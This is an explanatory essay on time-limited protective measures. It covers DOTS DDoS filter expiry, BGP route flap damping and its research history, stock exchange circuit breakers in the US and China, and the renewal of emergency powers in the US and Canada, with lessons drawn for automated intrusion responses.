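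When a client withdraws its request, the server may keep filtering for another 120 seconds by default, and during this period it should report the filter as active but terminating. Without the delay, an attacker who sent the flood in bursts could make the client repeatedly withdraw and renew its request, and each switch can change the path that traffic takes. If the client renews its request within the 120 seconds, the server may double the period, up to a maximum of 300 seconds. A mistaken filter can therefore stay active for up to five minutes after the client withdraws the request.

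### What the client's silence means

The filter expires if the client goes silent. This could be dangerous, because the flood might have cut the client off, and the filter would then lapse when the victim most needed it.

A flood is less likely to stop a client's renewals than it might seem, because it can fill the line into the victim's network while the line out still works. The client can then send renewals even if it receives no replies. It repeats each request until it gets a response, and may do so as often as every three seconds. Even if the network lost nine in ten messages at random, the chance of all 100 attempts over five minutes failing would be less than 1 in 30,000.

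If requests never lapsed, a crashed or discarded client could leave a filter running until a person noticed. The provider would have little basis for deciding whether to keep it, because the organisation that requested it had stopped communicating. With the recommended lifetime, the filter ends within an hour of the last renewal. This limits T, the duration of a wrongful measure in the earlier decision rule.

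A customer worried about losing contact during an attack can pre-authorise filtering with a request that takes effect only when contact is lost. The client and server exchange short "heartbeat" messages, by default every 30 seconds. The server treats contact as lost if it receives nothing from the client for 15 heartbeat intervals, or about seven and a half minutes. If the client's heartbeats still arrive but the server's go unanswered, the server must keep the session open, because this pattern suggests that a flood has filled the client's incoming line.

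Once this filtering has started, it continues even if contact is restored, until there is a normal reason to stop, such as the client withdrawing the request or the request's lifetime ending. The client therefore also has to keep renewing the advance request. Suppose it renewed an hour-long request 20 minutes before losing contact, leaving 40 minutes. Detecting the loss takes seven and a half minutes, so the filter runs for about 32 minutes. A customer that expects longer attacks needs a longer lifetime.

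The expiry doesn't protect against a client that is still running but making errors. If the software mistakes a busy sales period for an attack, it can renew its request every hour for weeks without a person reviewing it. Each renewal extends the measure without the fresh decision that would justify doing so.

DOTS partly addresses this by having the server report when the attack has stopped. The client should rely on this report instead of its own view, because traffic can look normal to the client only because the filter is working. The same ambiguity affects Defender's predictive shielding, but a DOTS server can resolve it more easily because it can measure how much traffic the filter is dropping.

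DOTS also limits who can be harmed by a false request. The server must not act on addresses outside the client's own network, so an intruder who takes over a client can trigger needless filtering only for the network he has already entered.

### Penalties that fade

Route flap damping addresses a different kind of overload. The internet's separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. When a link fails, the network behind it withdraws its route, then announces it again once the link recovers. If a faulty link repeatedly causes this, the route is flapping. Routers elsewhere have to recalculate after each change, and in the 1990s this work could make a router fail, which added to the load on others.

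*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) standardised a remedy that commercial routers already used for routes that "flap", or change too often. The router temporarily ignores such a route, for a period that depends on the route's recent history. A fixed delay would have been simpler, but it would have needed to last from tens of minutes to hours to stop flapping, and it would have delayed every ordinary change too.

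The router keeps a penalty score for each route. Each withdrawal adds points, and the score then halves over every half-life H:

P(t) = P₀·2^(−t/H).

Here P₀ is the score just after the latest change, and t is the time since then. The router suppresses the route when the score exceeds one threshold and restores it when the score falls below a lower one.

By default, Cisco routers add 1,000 points to a route's score for each withdrawal, ignore the route when the score exceeds 2,000, and restore it when the score falls below 750. The score halves every 15 minutes. Three withdrawals in quick succession produce 3,000 points, which decay to 750 in 30 minutes, so the router ignores the route for about half an hour. If the withdrawals come two minutes apart, the points from the first two have partly decayed by the time of the third, so the score peaks at about 2,740 and the router ignores the route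 for 28 minutes.

The gap between the thresholds keeps the block from switching on and off rapidly. If the router also restored routes at 2,000, a route with 2,100 points would return after about a minute, and its next failure would immediately suppress it again. With release at 750, every suppression lasts at least 21 minutes unless an operator intervenes. The remaining score also carries over when the router restores the route. One failure then raises the score to 1,750 and a second quick failure suppresses the route, whereas a route that starts from zero is suppressed only after three failures in quick succession.

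The formula does not catch slower flapping. If a route fails once every 15 minutes, its score after each failure is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, which approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it, so the router would keep using the route indefinitely. Villamizar and colleagues advised setting the half-life considerably longer than the interval between the failures an operator wants to stop.

They also suggested treating a route more leniently if it had no alternative, because suppressing it would cut off its addresses completely. Some operators were stricter with routes to smaller ranges of addresses, which usually serve fewer computers, and small sites disputed this. Both practices take into account the harm caused by suppressing a route, which the score doesn't measure. The standard also lets operators set a maximum suppression time, which is an hour by default on Cisco and Juniper routers.

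### One failure counted many times

Villamizar and colleagues wanted damping not to affect well-behaved routes. But *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could suppress a healthy route for up to an hour after a single failure and repair. By then, operators widely credited damping with keeping the internet stable, although Mao and colleagues knew of no rigorous study that had measured its effect.

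The problem comes from the way networks respond to a withdrawal. Each network tries other paths it has learned from its neighbours and announces its new choice. Many of these paths depend on the same failed link, so the networks have to discard them one after another before they treat the destination as unreachable. A router further away receives a message for each attempt and adds points each time, even though only one link has failed.

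Mao and colleagues give an example of five networks that all connect to one another. Network 1 has the only link to a destination, and an outside router, X, is connected only to network 5. When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 announces three increasingly long paths to the destination before it tells X that the route is withdrawn. With Cisco's settings, each changed path adds 500 points to X's score for the route and the withdrawal adds 1,000, so the score reaches almost 2,500 (3 × 500 + 1,000) and X suppresses the route. Even if network 1 repairs its link a few minutes later, X ignores the restored route and stays cut off from the destination until about 25 minutes after the withdrawal.

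Juniper's threshold of 3,000 doesn't prevent this. Its routers also add 1,000 points when a network announces a route again, so the repair itself raises the score to nearly 3,500 and triggers the suppression.

In simulations of five networks connected this way, damping suppressed the route for at least one outside router in every run. In the largest groups, the route took up to an hour to return, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. In a layout taken from part of the real internet, suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs. Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a small test network.

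Their evidence on how often this happened in practice is weaker. They examined one day of records from each of two public archives and found 8,533 and 6,828 sequences of messages that could have triggered a suppression. The records don't show how many routers used damping or how many healthy routes those routers suppressed.

RIPE, the forum of European network operators, had described the effect less clearly in its guidance since early 1998, according to *Route Flap Damping*, a 2002 message to one of its working groups. Operators therefore had some warning before the research appeared. The warning may have received little attention partly because the rule is simple and works correctly at each router. The problem appears only when many routers interact, so a test of one router would probably have missed it. In later simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping worked as intended only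 when a route kept flapping. When a route changed only a few times, damping delayed its recovery.

Well-connected sites suffered most, because extra connections usually give networks more paths to try, which produces more messages. Organisations often buy extra connections to stay online when one fails, but under damping those connections could get them cut off. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. In one artificial layout that Mao and colleagues simulated, suppression almost disappeared once there were more than 12 networks.

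Mao and colleagues proposed a way to count underlying events instead of messages. After a failure, each new path a network chooses is normally worse than the last. A router could therefore ignore a series of changes in one direction and add points only when the direction reverses. In simulations this removed the false suppressions, and the router needed at most eight additional messages to suppress a route that really was unstable. But networks would have to share how they ranked each route, which BGP didn't provide for.

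Security software that combines weak signals can make the same mistake. If one backup job sets off three alerts about a laptop, the alerts should count as one piece of evidence. A detector that treats them as three independent signs of an intrusion will overestimate the probability of an attack.

### From switching damping off to raising the threshold

RIPE published new guidance in May 2006. *RFC7196* (Smith, 2014), a message to a mailing list of Australian network operators, describes it as advice to switch off route flap damping, and many operators did so. In January 2013, RIPE recommended damping again, with different settings. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), an internet standard, then made similar recommendations.

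In a one-week experiment at one router, Pelsser and colleagues found that 3 per cent of address blocks produced 36 per cent of the messages. They therefore saw a case for damping, since a high threshold could suppress the worst of these blocks and leave ordinary failures alone. They recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators.

The second and third columns of this table are calculated from the formula, using Cisco's other default settings. The last two columns are measurements from a week in autumn 2010.

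| Suppression threshold | Immediate withdrawals needed | Shortest suppression | Share of address blocks suppressed | Reduction in routing messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 21 minutes | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 7 | 45 minutes | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 13 | 60 minutes | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the damping threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares nine in ten of the address blocks the router would otherwise have suppressed, but it also loses more than half of the reduction in messages. This seems a good trade-off if most of the spared blocks were healthy, as Pelsser and colleagues believe. But the figures don't separate healthy blocks from faulty ones, so they can't show what share of the suppressed blocks were faulty at either threshold.

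A higher threshold also makes each suppression longer, because the router still waits for the score to fall to 750. A healthy route that reaches 6,000 points will be unavailable for at least 45 minutes instead of 21. An operator could avoid this by raising the release threshold in proportion, to 2,250, but Pelsser and colleagues recommend changing only the suppression threshold because they wanted to reduce the danger of damping with as little change as possible.

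A threshold of 12,000 may have no effect on a router that keeps its other default settings. A score of 12,000 decays to 750 in exactly 60 minutes, the default maximum suppression time. If the router enforces that maximum by capping the score at 12,000, no route can exceed the threshold. Pelsser and colleagues warn that a router's settings limit how high the score can go, and they require manufacturers to raise a separate built-in limit to at least 50,000. An operator who chooses the cautious threshold therefore also has to check the maximum suppression time.

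Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to leave the default thresholds unchanged to avoid disrupting existing networks, even though they considered a threshold of 2,000 too aggressive. An operator who switches damping on without adjusting it therefore gets the setting that caused the trouble. The standard does allow a test mode, in which the router calculates which routes it would suppress but continues to use them. The operator can then look for healthy routes among them before letting the router suppress any.

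Higher thresholds offer only slight protection against deliberate abuse. An attacker can generate false flapping so that other networks suppress a victim's addresses, much as Enriquez's simulated intruder provoked Defender into disabling accounts. With Cisco's other defaults unchanged, raising the threshold to 6,000 means the attacker must cause at least seven withdrawals in quick succession instead of three, but a successful attack then cuts the victim off for longer.

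## Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically, using triggers they publish beforehand, and announce the end time when a halt begins. Route flap damping, by contrast, cuts a site off without notice of the reason or duration. Trading halts, known as circuit breakers, require no AI because a computer only has to compare a price with a threshold. American exchanges have used them since 1988, while China abandoned its version after four trading days.

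### The American rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's stock markets. Its *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes a market-wide rule based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' share prices. If the index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only the 20 per cent threshold applies.

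The exchanges explain the mechanics in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). Each morning a central data service publishes the three index levels that would trigger a halt that day. It receives a new index value every second, and when the index crosses a level, it alerts the exchanges, which halt every share. After 15 minutes they start reopening each share by auction, collecting orders to find a price at which buyers and sellers can trade. Trading resumes by default, without anyone having to decide that the market is calm enough. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so an index that hovers around minus 7 per cent can't keep stopping the market. (Routers avoid the same problem with a gap between their two suppression thresholds.)

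For single shares, the exchanges start with a milder measure, refusing trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares, the band extends 5, 10 or 20 per cent either way. If the price reaches the edge and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. One mistyped order should therefore not cause a pause if the price recovers within those 15 seconds.

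### Thresholds that were too close together

Exchanges introduced the market-wide rule after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force found that trading had broken down under the volume of orders, and argued that planned halts were better than those caused by chaos and system failure.

The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent of the index. Because the exchanges had set them in points, smaller percentage falls triggered a halt as the index rose. By October 1997, even the revised thresholds of 350 and 550 points were only about 4.5 and 7.1 per cent. On 27 October the fall reached 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day.

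The computers had measured the fall correctly, but SEC staff concluded that it hadn't justified a halt. The index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence that the market was running short of buyers. The MWCB Working Group recounts a consensus that low thresholds set close together and the prospect of closure may each have added to the selling.

Exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998. These proved too high on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The current thresholds, adopted in 2012, are a compromise between halting trading too readily and failing to halt it when needed.

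### Four days in China

China's rule took effect on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5 per cent in either direction, and closed the market for the day if the index moved 7 per cent.

The index fell through both thresholds on the first day. The CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at around 1:13 p.m. After trading resumed, the index reached the second threshold in only seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

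On 7 January, trading first halted at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened (Shanghai Daily, *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge*, 2016). The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) reports 14 minutes of trading in total before the market closed for the day, so the second fall took about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, the regulator admitted that the rule had amplified volatility.

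Many people blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it about. Suppose a shareholder can sell now at a discount s, or wait for a better price. Let q be the probability that the market closes before she sells, and L the further loss she expects if she is stuck with the shares overnight. Selling now pays if

q·L > s.

If L is 4 per cent and s is 1 per cent, she should sell once q exceeds 25 per cent. Her sale lowers the price slightly, which raises q for everyone else.

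China's thresholds made both q and L large. After the first halt, the index needed to fall only another two percentage points for trading to stop until the next day. In the United States, the index has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt, and that triggers only a second 15-minute halt.

| Episode | Fall at first halt | Next threshold | Consequence of the next threshold | Time from reopening to next threshold |
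|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | Market closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Market closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Market closed for the day | About 2 minutes |
| US, March 2020 (four days) | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Not reached |

A magnet effect could explain the speed of the second fall, but so could bad news. Traders also had reason to sell early even without a circuit breaker. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) explains that a temporary ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire the following week, and some analysts expected more than 1 trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market. Later research on prices within the trading day also disputes that China's rule had a magnet effect.

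The ban was itself an emergency measure, and its expiry date gave people a deadline to act. A known end date can therefore cause trouble if everything the measure held back returns at once.

The Shanghai Daily commentary *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) suggests letting trading continue after a threshold is reached, but only at the price that triggered it. Some shareholders could then still sell if they found buyers at that price, so they would have less reason to panic about being locked in.

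### Four halts in March 2020

The American rule had its main test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second. The market fell further after every halt, but its total fall for the day never reached 13 per cent.

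The public notices were good. On 18 March the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced that it had halted trading because the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent. The notice named the rule, gave 13:11:17 as the time trading would resume, and linked to instructions on placing orders during the halt. By contrast, when Defender isolates an employee's computer, the employee isn't given an end time or a contact.

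Coordination between exchanges was weaker. The futures exchange CME, where people trade contracts on the future value of the index, didn't receive the automatic alert. Its staff joined a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute after the index hit each threshold. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes. Options exchanges received the alert but still had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

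The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But prices might have settled anyway, and the exchanges were evaluating their own rule, with advice from large trading firms. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, announces similar results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to the study's abstract, as quoted by John Lothian News, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased after the halts.

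*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. It finds that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. The halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that they helped stabilise the market. The exchanges' study may have found smaller drawbacks because it looked at a longer period after each halt, and trading can be briefly disorderly at reopening but calmer over the whole day.

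The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders held back just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them sell faster. The MWCB Working Group argues less convincingly that neither threshold seemed to attract the index, because it kept falling after the 7 per cent halts and stopped at various levels short of 13 per cent. But those levels are weak evidence of whether selling sped up just before a threshold. On 16 March there was no time for a rush, because most of the index's shares hadn't yet opened on their main exchange.

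March 2020 also provided no test of closing the market for the day, which was probably the most damaging feature of China's system. In the American system, only the 20 per cent threshold closes the market for the day. The index never came close to it, so the MWCB Working Group draws no conclusion about it. The evidence supports short halts with distant thresholds, but it doesn't show what would happen if the index were down 18 per cent and approaching a closure.

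### Nearly 1,300 small halts on one morning

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses in individual shares and funds multiplied, but the market-wide halt was not triggered. Most of the trouble involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. If a fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, professional traders normally buy the fund and sell the holdings until the prices match. To do this, they must know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them.

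SEC staff reconstructed the morning in *Equity Market Volatility*, and Hedge Fund Alpha reprints their main findings under the same title. The NYSE opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and five minutes after the official start it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Many of the remaining shares were trading elsewhere, but buyers were scarce everywhere. Some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

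InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), an average of more than three each, and 220 were in other securities.

The index understated the fall, so the market-wide halt wasn't triggered. The NYSE was opening shares carefully by hand, and for those it hadn't yet opened, the index still used the previous trading day's closing prices. The index fell only 5.2 per cent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent and the fund's holdings fell 8 per cent. It is uncertain whether a general halt would have helped, since the fund regained its opening price within about five minutes of its low.

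Each pause could be reasonable for one share and still make a fund that holds it harder to price. If traders then stop buying the fund, its price falls and it pauses too. But this explains only part of what happened that morning, because few of the pauses were outside exchange-traded products. Gerig and Murphy attribute the fund pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, although all of those shares had opened on time. The pauses were therefore partly a result of the disorder.

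S&P Dow Jones Indices began calculating the index from prices on all exchanges. Another repair, described by the SEC (2016), gave the price bands a different starting point each morning to avoid pauses that didn't reflect extraordinary volatility.

The third change concerned how a pause ends. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading in a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange hadn't reopened it. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), they must wait until the main exchange has set a price through its usual procedure. If that exchange reports a technical failure, the others may resume without it, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeat pauses because trading would restart from a more reliable price.

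Ghanem left open whether a timer or a check should end the isolation of a computer. Stock exchanges use both to end a trading halt in a single share. The timer sets the earliest time the halt can end, a named party performs the check, and there is a fallback if that party can't act.

Exchanges planned a different rule for overnight trading, which was due to start on 6 December 2026. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) proposed temporary bands that generally extend 20 per cent beyond recent prices. The SEC has approved such bands, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Under Nasdaq's proposal, a share halted overnight by its main exchange stays halted until the session ends at 4 a.m. A five-minute pause would be of little use when few people are awake to trade, as would a short isolation by a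 security system when nobody is on duty.

### What applies to intrusions

A company can copy the notices and the fixed durations directly. It can also copy the spacing of thresholds, but it should judge the gap by how long a mistake takes to cross it, which has to be long enough for a person to intervene. In China, the market crossed the gap in seven minutes on the first day and two on the last. A company's software might isolate individual suspicious laptops and lock down the whole office once it has isolated seven. A faulty update that makes every laptop look infected would then trigger the lockdown within seconds. Raising the threshold to 70 might not help if the software isolates a hundred at once.

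Publishing the trigger is riskier for a company than for an exchange. An intruder who knows that copying 1,000 files sets off isolation can stop at 999. Like the traders in the magnet effect, he can also rush to steal everything he can as soon as the first machine goes offline. The company can still tell affected employees when a measure will end without publishing the trigger.

An exchange can also be far more certain than a security system that its trigger has been met. It can measure a 7 per cent fall, and although the index was out of date in August 2015, anyone could compare it with other prices. A security system has to infer an intrusion from ambiguous signs, so it can order an isolation when there has been no intrusion. A halt based on accurate prices can't be mistaken in that way, though it can still be an overreaction, as it probably was in 1997.

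A trading halt works by giving buyers time to place orders and sellers time to reconsider. Isolating a system for fifteen minutes won't make an intruder give up, so someone has to use that time to remove the intruder.

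## Emergency laws that lapse unless renewed

Legislatures also set end dates for emergency powers. A 15-minute trading halt ends on schedule, but a government can usually extend a state of emergency, so who decides on renewal often matters more than the time limit in the law.

The four rules compared here give that decision to different people. The American, Canadian and British statutes cover national emergencies. Rule 65(b) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is much narrower and lets a judge order someone to stop doing something before that person has had a chance to respond.

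| Rule | Trigger | Duration | Notice | Who renews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the Act doesn't define | One year | Proclamation to Congress and in the official journal, naming the powers used | The president |
| Canada's Emergencies Act (1988), public order emergency | The cabinet reasonably believes that a defined emergency exists | 30 days | Reasons to both Houses within seven sitting days | The cabinet, subject to confirmation by both Houses |
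| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | An urgent, serious emergency that existing law may not handle | 30 days at most; seven after presentation to Parliament unless both Houses approve | Regulations go to Parliament as soon as practicable | Ministers make new regulations, which both Houses must approve |
| US Federal Rule 65(b) | Sworn facts show irreparable harm before the other side can be heard | 14 days | Written order giving the hour, the harm and the reason for not notifying the other side | The judge, for good cause, or the restrained party by consent |

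### Emergencies that presidents renew

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had continued after their causes had ended. Becky Little writes in History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force. The oldest was the bank emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The Act ended all four and set each new emergency to expire after one year.

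The president declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the declaration has legal effect only if he specifies which laws he will act under. To renew it, he publishes a notice that the emergency continues. A declaration can give the president about 150 legal powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets them freeze foreign property and block transactions.

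The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Based on the renewals it records, 48 were in force on that date. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* also gives a total of 48.

| Age on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies in force |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 12 |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 |
| 1 to 10 years | 21 |
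| Less than a year | 3 |

The total is slightly uncertain because it includes a 2019 border emergency that President Biden ended in 2021 and President Trump reinstated in 2025, and leaves out six recent entries with no recorded renewal. In August 2026, the president declared another emergency in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

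The oldest emergency still in effect dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. It has lasted longer than the 43 years between Roosevelt's bank emergency and the Act, which was meant to prevent such long emergencies.

The number in force has also grown, from about 30 in February 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) to 38 two years later (Federation of American Scientists, 2021). New declarations alone don't explain these totals. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). If each had lasted only a year, fewer than two would have been in force at a time on average.

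Most of these 48 emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals, so Americans don't live under 48 sets of emergency restrictions. A president may have good reasons to keep sanctions for decades. But in that time Congress could pass an ordinary law, so the original case for emergency power no longer applies.

### What a renewal decides

The published reasons for renewing an emergency are often very short, even though each renewal is supposed to be a fresh decision. CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the September 2024 notice renewing the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The main reason given in the notice is that "the terrorist threat continues". Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes the same words from the 2026 notice, which a different president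 issued.

Truthout also quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked with the sanctions framework that President Bush created that month. She says that nobody decided it should be permanent, and that renewal continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Even a president who doubts that a terrorism emergency is still necessary has a reason to renew it. He will face blame if it ends shortly before an attack, while a needless renewal does him almost no political harm.

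Emergencies don't necessarily end when conditions improve, either. In December 2026 the White House renewed its emergency over the global drug trade, even though overdose deaths had fallen by 14 per cent according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026). The fall might show that the measures are working or that they are less necessary, and the Act doesn't require the president to say which.

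An emergency can outlast the measure it was declared to support. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump imposed under IEEPA. A month later he renewed the emergency behind his worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs, according to the Brennan Center's list. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order on Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

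Presidents have also used emergency declarations to get around another law's expiry. The Brennan Center lists six declarations titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", issued between 1983 and 2001. The Export Administration Act, which authorized those regulations, kept lapsing, so presidents declared emergencies to keep the regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, but the latest of the six emergencies was still in force in June 2026.

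Of the 56 emergencies that American presidents had declared by June 2016, 32 were no longer in force ten years later. Presidents ended most of those by order, sometimes because another emergency had replaced them. Only about five of the 91 emergencies on the list seem to have ended by expiring. One was the 2009 swine flu emergency, which no president appears to have renewed or terminated. Another, concerning Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but its expiry made little practical difference because a newer emergency already protected the same property.

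The Brennan Center also says, apparently wrongly, that a 1995 emergency over Iran "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018. Its reason is that President Obama had issued the previous one-year renewal on 13 January 2017 and the next came only on 12 March 2018. Under the Act, however, the year runs from the anniversary of the declaration, 15 March, and a renewal is valid if it is published in the 90 days before then. The 2018 notice was published three days before the deadline. The disagreement shows why an emergency notice should state the exact date the measure will end.

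### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the 1976 Act originally let the two Houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. To end an emergency, Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each House.

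If all 100 senators vote, the president therefore needs only 34 of them to keep an emergency in force. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives failed to override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed, but he had already announced that he would let the emergency end that May.

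The Act requires each House of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. If Congress does nothing, the emergency continues, whereas under a renewal requirement it would end. Truthout incorrectly says that Congress is supposed to renew emergencies every six months.

Diamond argues that this weakness has encouraged abuse. He calculates that in his second term President Trump is on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as the average for a presidential term this century. The count covers orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so it measures how often presidents use such powers, not how justified each use is. Diamond's example of the energy emergency is more persuasive. Trump declared it in January 2025, saying that the country produced too little energy, while his administration obstructed new wind power.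 He renewed it a year later without further explanation.

Diamond works for an organisation that develops legal doctrine on energy and the environment, and supporters of the energy policy would dispute his account of its purpose. But his point about the Act doesn't depend on that dispute. Under the Act, the person who benefits from the power decides both whether an emergency exists and whether it continues.

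Courts offer only a partial remedy. American judges often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question, although they do rule on whether a law permits a particular measure, as in the tariffs case. Some laws require only a declared emergency, which leaves judges little to examine. Diamond wants courts to examine the government's reasons more closely when there are signs of bad faith. He considers reform by Congress essential but unlikely in the next three years, because President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

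### Nine days in Canada

Canada's Emergencies Act sets a higher threshold. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must also seriously threaten the country's sovereignty or security, or else seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceed a province's capacity or authority. For a public order emergency, the cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to the security of Canada.

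Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). Protesters against COVID-19 restrictions had filled central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures restricted public assemblies, banned support for participants and directed banks to freeze assets. Banks could do this without a court order, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*.

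| Event | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|
| House of Commons confirms the emergency, 185 votes to 151 | 7 days |
| Government revokes the emergency | 9 days |
| Public inquiry finds that the legal threshold was met | 1 year |
| Federal Court finds the declaration unreasonable | 1 year and 11 months |
| Federal Court of Appeal agrees | 3 years and 11 months |
| Supreme Court agrees to hear the government's appeal | 4 years and 8 months |

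The 30-day limit never took effect, because the government revoked the emergency on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it. The approaching Senate vote may have sped up the decision, but police had also cleared the streets of Ottawa by then, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

The Act requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days after an emergency ends, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Nobody has to sue or prove wrongdoing to trigger it. When the government declares an emergency, it therefore knows that someone will examine its reasons in public, though it appoints that person.

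The commissioner, Paul Rouleau, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the high threshold for using the Act. He did not consider the factual basis for this conclusion overwhelming and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with it. Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* notes that he also described problems with policing and with coordination between levels of government. He criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen once they had stopped taking part in the protests.

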